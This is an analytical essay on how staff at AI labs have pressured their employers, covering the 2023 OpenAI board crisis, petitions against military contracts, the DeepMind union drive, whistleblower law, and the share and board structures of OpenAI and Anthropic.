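The directors faced pressure from several sides at once.

Investors had no vote over OpenAI's nonprofit board, but they could lobby, threaten to sue and refuse to put in more money. Thrive Capital, which was about to buy shares from staff, wanted Altman back, as did Sequoia Capital. Some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero.

Microsoft had no vote either, but OpenAI depended on its computers. Zilis recalled that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Over the weekend, Nadella and Altman rejected a compromise D'Angelo was trying to arrange on the board's membership.

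OpenAI also risked losing customers, more than 100 of whom contacted Anthropic, according to *The Information*. An OpenAI lawyer told Toner that the firing might cause the company to collapse, and that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign at once. Shear, whom the directors had just hired, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. If he had resigned, they would have needed a fourth chief executive in less than a week.

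The order of events helps show how much the letter itself mattered. If *The Verge* was right, the directors had nearly given in on Saturday, two days before the letter became public. After it did, they held on for more than a day. On Sunday night, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But within hours, early on Monday, she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

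Those messages also show that Altman knew about the letter in advance and discussed its timing. The letter was therefore part of his negotiation as well as a protest by staff, though the signatures may still have been sincere.

OpenAI risked collapse largely because its staff might leave. Its customers and investors would have had less to fear from a new chief executive if the researchers had been content to stay. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She and Sutskever both had doubts about Altman, so their agreement on this point is some evidence for it, though both had also changed sides and had reason to justify doing so.

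The board therefore probably gave way mainly because it expected staff to leave, and Microsoft's offer made that threat believable. The letter showed how many employees were threatening to go, and it ruled out the directors' remaining plan, which was to run OpenAI under Shear. It explains the terms of the settlement less well, because D'Angelo kept his board seat and Altman did not regain his. A board that had simply surrendered to 747 signatures would have conceded both seats. The three outside directors have said less than Sutskever about why they yielded, so this judgement relies heavily on the timing and on people who wanted Altman back.

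### The $86 billion tender offer

OpenAI's staff had an unusually large sum at stake that week. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer for their profit participation units at a company valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation earlier in 2023. *The Information* reported that Altman's removal put the sale at risk, and later reported that it would go ahead after his return.

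If the company's value had fallen back to its early 2023 level, the $25 billion in Lightcap's estimate would have shrunk to about $8 billion, a paper loss of nearly $17 billion, or $22 million for the average employee. If the tender offer had been cancelled, employees would also have lost the chance to sell at any price. Signing the letter was an easy financial decision for a long-serving engineer who hoped to buy a house with the proceeds.

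The financial explanation fits some people better than others. OpenAI had roughly doubled its workforce in 2023, and new staff at the time had to wait a year before any equity vested. Perhaps half the signers therefore had nothing to sell in the tender offer, although a lower valuation would still have reduced the value of their unvested grants. Sutskever voted to fire Altman despite having about $4 billion in vested equity, apparently more than any other individual. He testified that he was not worried about losing it, but he may not have seen the risk to his equity because he had not expected staff to object.

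The three directors without equity held out longest, as the financial explanation predicts, but they also knew the staff least well. Sutskever said he had seen McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings.

### Other reasons to sign

Loyalty to Altman and Brockman clearly motivated some people. Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Senior researchers can easily find work, and investors were already interested in backing a new company under Altman, but the three took a risk that most signers did not. Hundreds of employees posted hearts or "OpenAI is nothing without its people". According to The Guardian, one researcher wrote that everyone was united and that this was "not a civil war".

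However, a person could sign without having confidence in Altman. Murati's name was first on the list, yet a year earlier she had given Altman written complaints about his management, and she had supplied much of the material for Sutskever's memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She wanted him back because she thought the company would not survive otherwise and did not trust the process the directors had followed.

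Anger at that process is easy to understand. The directors had removed a popular chief executive and explained it in one vague sentence, and even Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reason. Murati could have told her colleagues that she had raised concerns herself. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in doing so. By Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see which way opinion went and didn't realize that she was the one shaping it.

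Many signers may also have believed that OpenAI's mission required a working company. The letter accused the directors of undermining the mission, but people with a financial motive would have had good reason to write the same thing. Idealistic employees also had to accept that carrying out the threat to move to Microsoft would have put the research under an ordinary listed company, beyond any nonprofit's control.

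Staff also faced pressure from colleagues. *Business Insider* reported that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned others late on Sunday night, and that some people felt pushed to sign. One employee publicly disagreed, saying that half the company had signed between two and three in the morning and that peer pressure could not have achieved this. But a round of phone calls would also produce a rush at that hour. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was defending her own decision, but the fear was reasonable on Monday night, when a list of those who had not signed would have had only 23 names.

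### Evidence that would separate the motives

Because 97 per cent of staff signed, we can learn little from the names. We could learn more from the order in which people signed and from what each person owned and knew at the time.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Money | People who could sell in the tender offer signed earlier than colleagues in the same team who could not |
| Loyalty | Altman's close colleagues signed first, whatever they owned, and would have followed him for less pay |
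| Anger at the process | Support would have dropped if the directors had published their reasons |
| Belief in the mission | Signers would have accepted another chief executive who could keep the company together |
| Peer pressure | Signatures arrived in bursts, soon after a manager signed, and a secret ballot would have shown less support |

OpenAI presumably still has its grant records, and whoever organized the letter may know when people signed. Nobody has published a comparison of the grants and signing times. Interviews now would help less, because signers know how the dispute ended and what their units became worth.

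On the available evidence, money was reason enough for most long-serving staff to sign, but that doesn't show they signed for the money. Almost every motive was a reason to sign that weekend, so an employee who admired Altman, resented the directors, believed in the mission and owned $10 million of units didn't have to choose among them. Murati is one of the few people whose motives visibly conflicted, and she signed to save the company despite her doubts about Altman.

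### A correction by staff, or a defeat for the nonprofit

The case for the staff rests on how badly the directors handled the decision. They relied on a memo that drew much of its content from one executive. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several of the people it named and knew of no other director who had. The directors gave Altman no hearing, surprised their main partner and went through two interim chief executives in three days. They seem to have had no plan for a staff revolt. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have continued at Microsoft or other companies, and the nonprofit would have controlled nothing. On this view, employees understood sooner and better than a distant board what the company could survive, and they used the only power they had. Their letter forced a settlement that included new directors and an outside investigation.

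The opposing case is that the directors used a power that OpenAI's structure gave them. The founders had put a nonprofit in charge so that people with no financial interest could overrule those who had one. The independent directors concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and they dismissed him. Much of their evidence came from the two executives who had worked most closely with him on research. Employees who held $25 billion of equity, and who had not seen the evidence, then threatened to wreck the company unless the directors resigned. The directors' critics cited that danger as proof of bad judgement. Within four months, Altman had rejoined the board, without any of the three people who had left it over his dismissal.

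Both accounts get the facts largely right, and they disagree mainly over whether staff were entitled to overrule the board. The weakest point in the employees' case is that they demanded Altman's return before they knew why he had gone. They could have asked for the evidence and an outside inquiry first, and threatened to leave only if the directors refused. However, the directors were withholding that evidence, which is the weakest point in their own case. They may have had legal reasons for silence, and speaking might have exposed Murati, but 770 people had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being told the details of the accusation against him.

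The second account is stronger on the question of control. The directors had full legal authority, no equity to protect and what they considered serious reasons, yet they lost within five days. Better preparation might have saved them. Fewer people might have signed if the directors had secured Murati's public support, warned Microsoft and given staff even a few of McCauley's six examples on the Friday. But whatever the staff's motives were, a board that needs the consent of staff and a supplier to dismiss a chief executive has less independence than OpenAI's charter promised.

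## Other letters, group departures and union campaigns

OpenAI's employees had two unusual advantages in November 2023: they were nearly unanimous, and another company had offered to hire them all. Staff in other disputes have had to rely on petitions, resignations, court filings and union law. The outcomes of those disputes help test the idea that a company gives way when it expects to lose more from departures than it would gain by holding firm.

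### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. The following spring, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees, so just under 5 per cent signed. The petition warned that the work would make it harder to recruit but didn't threaten resignations, though about a dozen people did resign.

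Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, and let it run out in 2019. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Giving way cost Google little, because the contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web. If replacing one specialist cost $1 million, a dozen resignations would have cost more than the contract was worth. Emails leaked to The Intercept showed that Google had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, but even that was about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. The Pentagon gave the work to Palantir, and the programme continued.

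Google has been less accommodating since. In 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Some of them had occupied company offices, which gave Google grounds for dismissal that a petition would not have. The same year, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 per cent of the lab, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, *Time* reported. The share was about the same as in 2018, but this time Google kept the contracts. In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its website.

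### Leaving without making a demand

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. About a dozen colleagues, perhaps a tenth of the company, left around the same time, and several of them founded Anthropic with him in 2021. They made no public demand and set no deadline. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

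OpenAI therefore had nothing to concede, and it kept selling access to its models and working closely with Microsoft. The departures mattered more later, because the founders had started a rival with a strong interest in safety, which gave OpenAI's unhappy researchers somewhere to go.

Other groups also left without making a public demand. By February 2026, half of xAI's 12-person founding team had left, two of them within about a day of each other. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation. In January 2026, Mira Murati announced that Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, was leaving. OpenAI said the same day that it was hiring Zoph, another co-founder, Luke Metz, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Nobody has shown that the three used the prospect of moving to bargain with Murati before they left.

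Departures can also put pressure on a leader even if nobody organises them. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) connects Demis Hassabis's exit with low morale, late models and a "talent exodus". If the exodus contributed to his exit, it had a larger effect than most of the letters. But delays and exhaustion could have caused both the resignations and his exit.

### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

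Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. They had led a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the time the team began. Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month. Sutskever started a new company.

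OpenAI dissolved the team within days. It also created a safety committee of directors, including Altman, but this was much less than the departing researchers had wanted. Their exit fits Hirschman's warning that the people who care most leave first, since OpenAI lost the two people best placed to argue for more safety research from inside.

In June, 13 people published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signers said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and they asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower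 protections*. They also asked AI companies for an anonymous way to report risks to directors, regulators and independent experts.

Most of the signers had already left, and none of the others threatened to. Platformer criticised the signers for giving few details of what they thought OpenAI had done wrong, though the agreements they were protesting against may partly explain the lack of detail. OpenAI had already released most former staff from their promises of silence in May, after Kelsey Piper's reporting, so the letter didn't cause that change. Its demands influenced later legislation more than they influenced the labs.

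### Former staff and OpenAI's restructuring

Former employees can't threaten to resign, so those who opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control appealed to people with legal power over the company. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, giving their account of how much OpenAI had relied on its nonprofit mission to recruit staff. The same month, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI staff, signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

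OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring, which gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to compromise than the opinions of a dozen former employees did. The former employees may still have helped by giving the officials inside knowledge and a reason to examine the plan more closely. The signers did not get everything they wanted, since OpenAI went ahead with a revised restructuring that October.

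### Letters during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop limits on military use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

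On the evening of 26 February, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gives almost 1,000. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so even the highest count is about 0.5 per cent of their combined workforce. The share of AI researchers who signed was certainly higher, because most of Alphabet's staff do other work. In a separate letter, more than 100 Google AI employees asked the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, according to The Decoder.

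The public letter didn't threaten resignations, and no employer had offered to hire the signers. OpenAI and Google both later signed agreements with the Pentagon.

Google staff tried again in April, when more than 600 signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that secrecy would keep them from knowing how the military used their models (Quartz, *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai*, 2026). They also wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military (Fortune, 2026).

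Refusing the Pentagon had become much riskier than in 2018. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Google risked a similar penalty as well as losing the contract. Current and former employees also told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened staff's bargaining power, and only about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's workforce signed the April letter.

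Amodei publicly defended the same two limits, so the dispute doesn't show that Anthropic's staff forced the company's refusal. But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers later complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it would withdraw from a military project on drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The decision came before either letter, so staff with a formal role in reviewing projects may sometimes achieve more than several hundred colleagues who sign a petition.

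### DeepMind's union campaign

In May 2026, days after the classified deal, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize* describes this as an attempt to form the first union at a frontier AI lab. The campaign seeks:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries
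- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds

The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* reports that DeepMind's British workers voted 98 per cent to unionise, but only CWU members voted, and the unions have not published how many there were. The claim covered about 1,000 people. If 100 members voted, the result would show strong support among them but would be weak evidence of what the other 900 people wanted.

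Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise a union (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). In November 2025, the committee published papers on an earlier application by the same unions covering Google's British company (Central Arbitration Committee, 2025, *CAC Outcome*).

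Changes to British employment law have made union recognition easier to win. Unions used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the group they wanted to represent. In a group of 1,200, that meant at least 480 votes in favour. Since April 2026 a simple majority of the votes cast has been enough, so if 600 of those 1,200 people vote, a union can win with 301 votes. Another change gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and in November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

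*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter sympathetic to the campaign, reported on 1 December that 1,200 London staff would vote soon. Organisers hope for turnout above 50 per cent. They told Steinhorn they want a union before employers can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

Winning the ballot would not give staff control over military contracts. Compulsory recognition requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind argues that the unions can't go beyond those subjects. The unions' own material supports this argument, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* seeks staff backing for bargaining over exactly those three. Google could agree to discuss ethics as well, but the committee can't force it to.

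The unions' strongest threat is to withhold work. Campaigners have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep their jobs but avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Staff could do this without a rival employer to move to, and they would sacrifice less than by resigning. A research strike is also hard to detect, since a researcher may fail to improve a model for many reasons. Google could probably tolerate a short one, because the existing model would keep running. British law protects industrial action only when a dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. A demand for a right to refuse projects might qualify, but a demand to cancel a contract with the Pentagon probably would not.

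Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind worries about losing people and has had no layoffs in years. The staff who told Nolan that layoffs had reduced their leverage were describing Google and the technology industry generally. Both accounts can be true, because a specialist who trains Gemini can be hard to replace even while Google cuts other jobs.

Sofia Liguori's resignation may already have produced a concession. Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union drive, left DeepMind in October over current military contracts (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Several other DeepMind workers had also resigned or spoken to the BBC about military use (relayed by Slashdot (2026), in *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). Liguori published a contract clause that bars researchers for life from disparaging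 DeepMind, and other London staff complained about the legal limits on what they could say in public (Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking at changing the clause in existing contracts. That would be a far smaller concession than giving up its military work.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

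*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest staff letter of the year, had the support of lab leaders. It asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research, and its signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. Anthropic endorsed it as a company (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive supports. Still, 394 OpenAI employees publicly supported the letter, which may have helped later critics find one another.

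By September, some researchers were openly opposing their own executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised in public. Curi also reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, one on independent audits in California, and that employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

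An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. This is plausible because a $25 million donation is small next to the pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars that labs have offered to a few individuals. However, OpenAI said its policy positions follow from how fast its technology is advancing, and executives also had to deal with safety incidents and public hostility to AI. Nobody has reported that the researchers threatened to leave over the donation.

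On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three said they had followed the norms of the time and denied leaking a story about new model designs to *The Information*. By their account, Korbak had dealt with the outside evaluator METR as part of an incident investigation, senior colleagues knew of Balesni's work with other companies, and Wang had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

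The fired researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its promise of regular access for outside evaluators, avoid model designs that make an AI's reasoning harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. They also warned that the firings would make colleagues afraid to speak. Dent (2026) emphasises this warning in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. Either way, the firings made dissent look riskier, and so probably made colleagues less willing to sign the next letter.

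Individual safety staff kept resigning. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn and argued that labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was unusual because senior colleagues endorsed the warning while keeping their jobs, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Those colleagues could continue to argue from inside the company.

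In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees thought unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and some wanted to halt all new training, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). These are anonymous accounts of disagreement, not a joint threat. A halt would be a much larger concession than any that staff have won so far, because the lab could fall behind its rivals.

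### Legal protection for staff who stay

American labour law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. For example, an employer may not fire engineers for complaining together about a vesting rule. Protection is much less certain when staff object to a customer or product, because they have to connect the objection to their own working conditions. A demand to reinstate a chief executive raises the same difficulty.

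The law also excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. Many senior researchers lead teams, so some of the people whose departure would hurt a lab most have the least protection when they organise. Even a protected employee may wait years for a ruling, and the usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay. Strikes are legal, but an employer may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions.

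California also bars employers from threatening employees with dismissal to make them adopt or abandon a political position. This could protect someone who signs a petition to Congress or criticises an executive's political donation, though it gives no right to disclose company secrets.

California's general whistleblower law protects people who report a suspected breach of the law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. Before 2026, however, a lab could do something dangerous without breaking any specific law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars frontier model developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure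 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a product engineer who finds the same danger may not. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

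These rules provide part of what the "Right to Warn" signers asked for, but they don't protect employees who speak to journalists or outside researchers. The three people OpenAI fired worked on safety and may well have been covered employees. If OpenAI fired them over what they told METR, SB 53 would probably not protect them, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

Since its listing, Anthropic has also been covered by the federal law that protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud. A researcher who believes the company has misled investors about a model's dangers may therefore have two separate protections.

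British whistleblowing law protects workers in any job who reasonably believe they are exposing certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a danger to health or safety, in the public interest. A contract can't override this, so DeepMind's lifelong clause can't lawfully stop a former researcher from making these disclosures. But the law protects disclosures to the press only in narrow circumstances, and it may not cover a moral objection to a lawful military contract. It protects union members more firmly, since an employer may not dismiss someone for joining a union or campaigning for recognition.

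### Comparing the outcomes

The table includes November 2023 for comparison. The shares are approximate, and those for Google use Alphabet's whole workforce.

| Case | People involved | Form of action | Threat to leave and destination | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 (5%) | petition | no joint threat, but about a dozen left | let the contract expire |
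| Anthropic's founding, 2020–21 | about a dozen (perhaps 10%) | departure | left for their own startup | made no known concession |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | 747 (97%) | letter | yes, to Microsoft | reinstated Altman |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | 13, mostly former staff | letter | none | made no joint agreement with the signers |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | 12 former staff on the brief, 9 on the letter | court filing and letter | not possible | kept nonprofit control |
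| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | almost 1,000 (0.5%) | letter | none | Google and OpenAI signed Pentagon deals |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | over 600 (0.3%) | letter | none | signed the classified deal |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | group of 1,000–1,200 | union claim | none, but research strikes under discussion | refused voluntary recognition, then entered talks |
| Brockman's donation, 2026 | unknown | public criticism | none reported | Brockman dropped the $25 million plan |

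Staff have won concessions without openly threatening to leave, mainly when the company had little to lose by conceding or when someone else with power wanted the same thing. Google could give up Maven without losing much, and OpenAI needed the attorneys general to accept its restructuring. When companies risked losing a large government customer, letters from less than 1 per cent of the workforce led to no publicly visible change. Staff have overturned a board's choice of chief executive only once, when they explicitly threatened to leave and all had somewhere else to work.

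These nine cases are consistent with the bargaining rule, but they are a weak test of it. There are few of them, and once a company has made a concession, it is easy to decide that it gave up little. The public cases are also a biased sample. If a manager quietly drops a project after five engineers object, there is no public letter, and a petition that stalls at 20 names may never leave the company's internal network. The companies that gave way usually had other reasons too. DeepMind's dispute may be better evidence, because the staff have set out their demands before anyone knows the result, and a research strike would show how much Google is prepared to lose to keep its military contracts.

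## Formal votes for founders, trustees and staff

DeepMind's staff want a right to bargain, but even if they win it, Google can refuse to discuss military contracts. A vote written into a company's charter is stronger because the result binds the company. In Germany, for example, employees elect half the supervisory board of most companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the shareholders' side has the tie-breaking vote. A charter can also shield a board from its staff by having the directors chosen by people whom employees can't vote out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, and Anthropic has also given its employees a limited vote.

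### Who chooses OpenAI's directors

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can appoint and remove every director, although it owns only 26 per cent of the shares. OpenAI confirmed this power in an agreement with California's attorney general as part of the October 2025 restructuring, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Staff now hold common stock instead of profit units. Common stock often carries votes on matters such as a merger, but at OpenAI it gives staff no say over who sits on the board, however much they own.

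The agreement also gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Otherwise the chief executive or a deputy decides, after advice from an internal safety group. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

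None of this would stop a repeat of the November 2023 staff revolt. The Foundation may even be easier to threaten now, because so much of what it can do for its mission depends on OpenAI's share price. Its stake would be worth $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking. If a mass departure halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose more than $160 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work, which even directors who care only about the mission would have to consider.

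### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from money much more elaborately. Its charter creates five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | the public, the founders and others | yes | one per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, unless the law requires one |
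| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven founders | no | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | no | elects four of the seven directors |
| E | employees other than the founders | no | only on "certain limited matters" |

The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The founders win it whenever they agree, and the company can't dilute their 50.1 per cent by issuing more shares. Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

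Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters story from August 2026, described the plan as the first to give Anthropic's leaders extra votes, and put Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2 per cent. The company then asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders also gained influence over a board seat that had belonged to investors. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director and common shareholders elected two, but now the general vote fills all three seats.

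If a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote the founders' share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

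### The trust and its four seats

The trust has five seats for trustees. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote, as Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies where a single holder controls a majority of the board, as the trust does at Anthropic.

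Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company's filing, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Their majority of four board seats out of seven is less secure than it looks, because one of the four appointments needs additional approval, according to Zinner, and a single vacancy among the four is enough to remove the majority.

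The trust had such a vacancy in October 2026. It had filled only three of its seats, so the board had equal numbers of directors chosen by the trust and by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a LessWrong writer called loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless they had a conflict of interest. Until the trustees filled the seat, the trust had to persuade at least one director it had not chosen to get a formal majority.

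### How many votes staff have

Employees who own Class A shares can vote them like any other holder. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares. Amazon and Google hold 28 per cent of them, and the company's own Public Benefit Fund holds about 5 per cent. None of these shares carry general votes, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The options and RSUs outstanding at the listing cover another 2.8 billion shares. If all of those became Class A shares and employees sold none, they would make up about 19 per cent of the class and so carry about 9 per cent of the general vote.

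Those votes can't defeat a united group of founders, but they could decide the result if the founders disagreed. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share follows the Class A vote. If every employee then voted one way and the other Class A holders voted 60 to 40 against them, the employees' side would win with about 51 per cent. Staff votes would also matter more once the founders' share expired, unless staff had by then sold most of their stock and the votes that go with it.

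Class E is different because it has no economic value. On the cover page of its registration statement, Anthropic says that it will issue these shares to employees other than the co-founders and that the shares will carry votes only on certain limited matters. The cover page doesn't list those matters, the majority required or the number of votes for each employee, so it is unclear from the cover page whether Class E gives employees real or only symbolic power.

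### Can founders and staff overrule the trust?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes from the filing that the founders can largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and can overrule the trust if employees join them.

They could not do so through the general vote, because the trust's four seats lie outside it. Even if the founders and every holder of Class A voted together, they would elect only three directors. Mowshowitz's reading therefore depends on a special power to change the trust or cancel its share. Class E could plausibly give staff their part in that power, but the cover page doesn't establish that it does.

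Other evidence suggests that the procedure is more demanding. The charter in force before the listing had no provision letting shareholders override the trust. According to loops, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required large majorities of several classes and the trust's consent. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent would have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote in early October. Stokel-Walker also says that changing the listed company's structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

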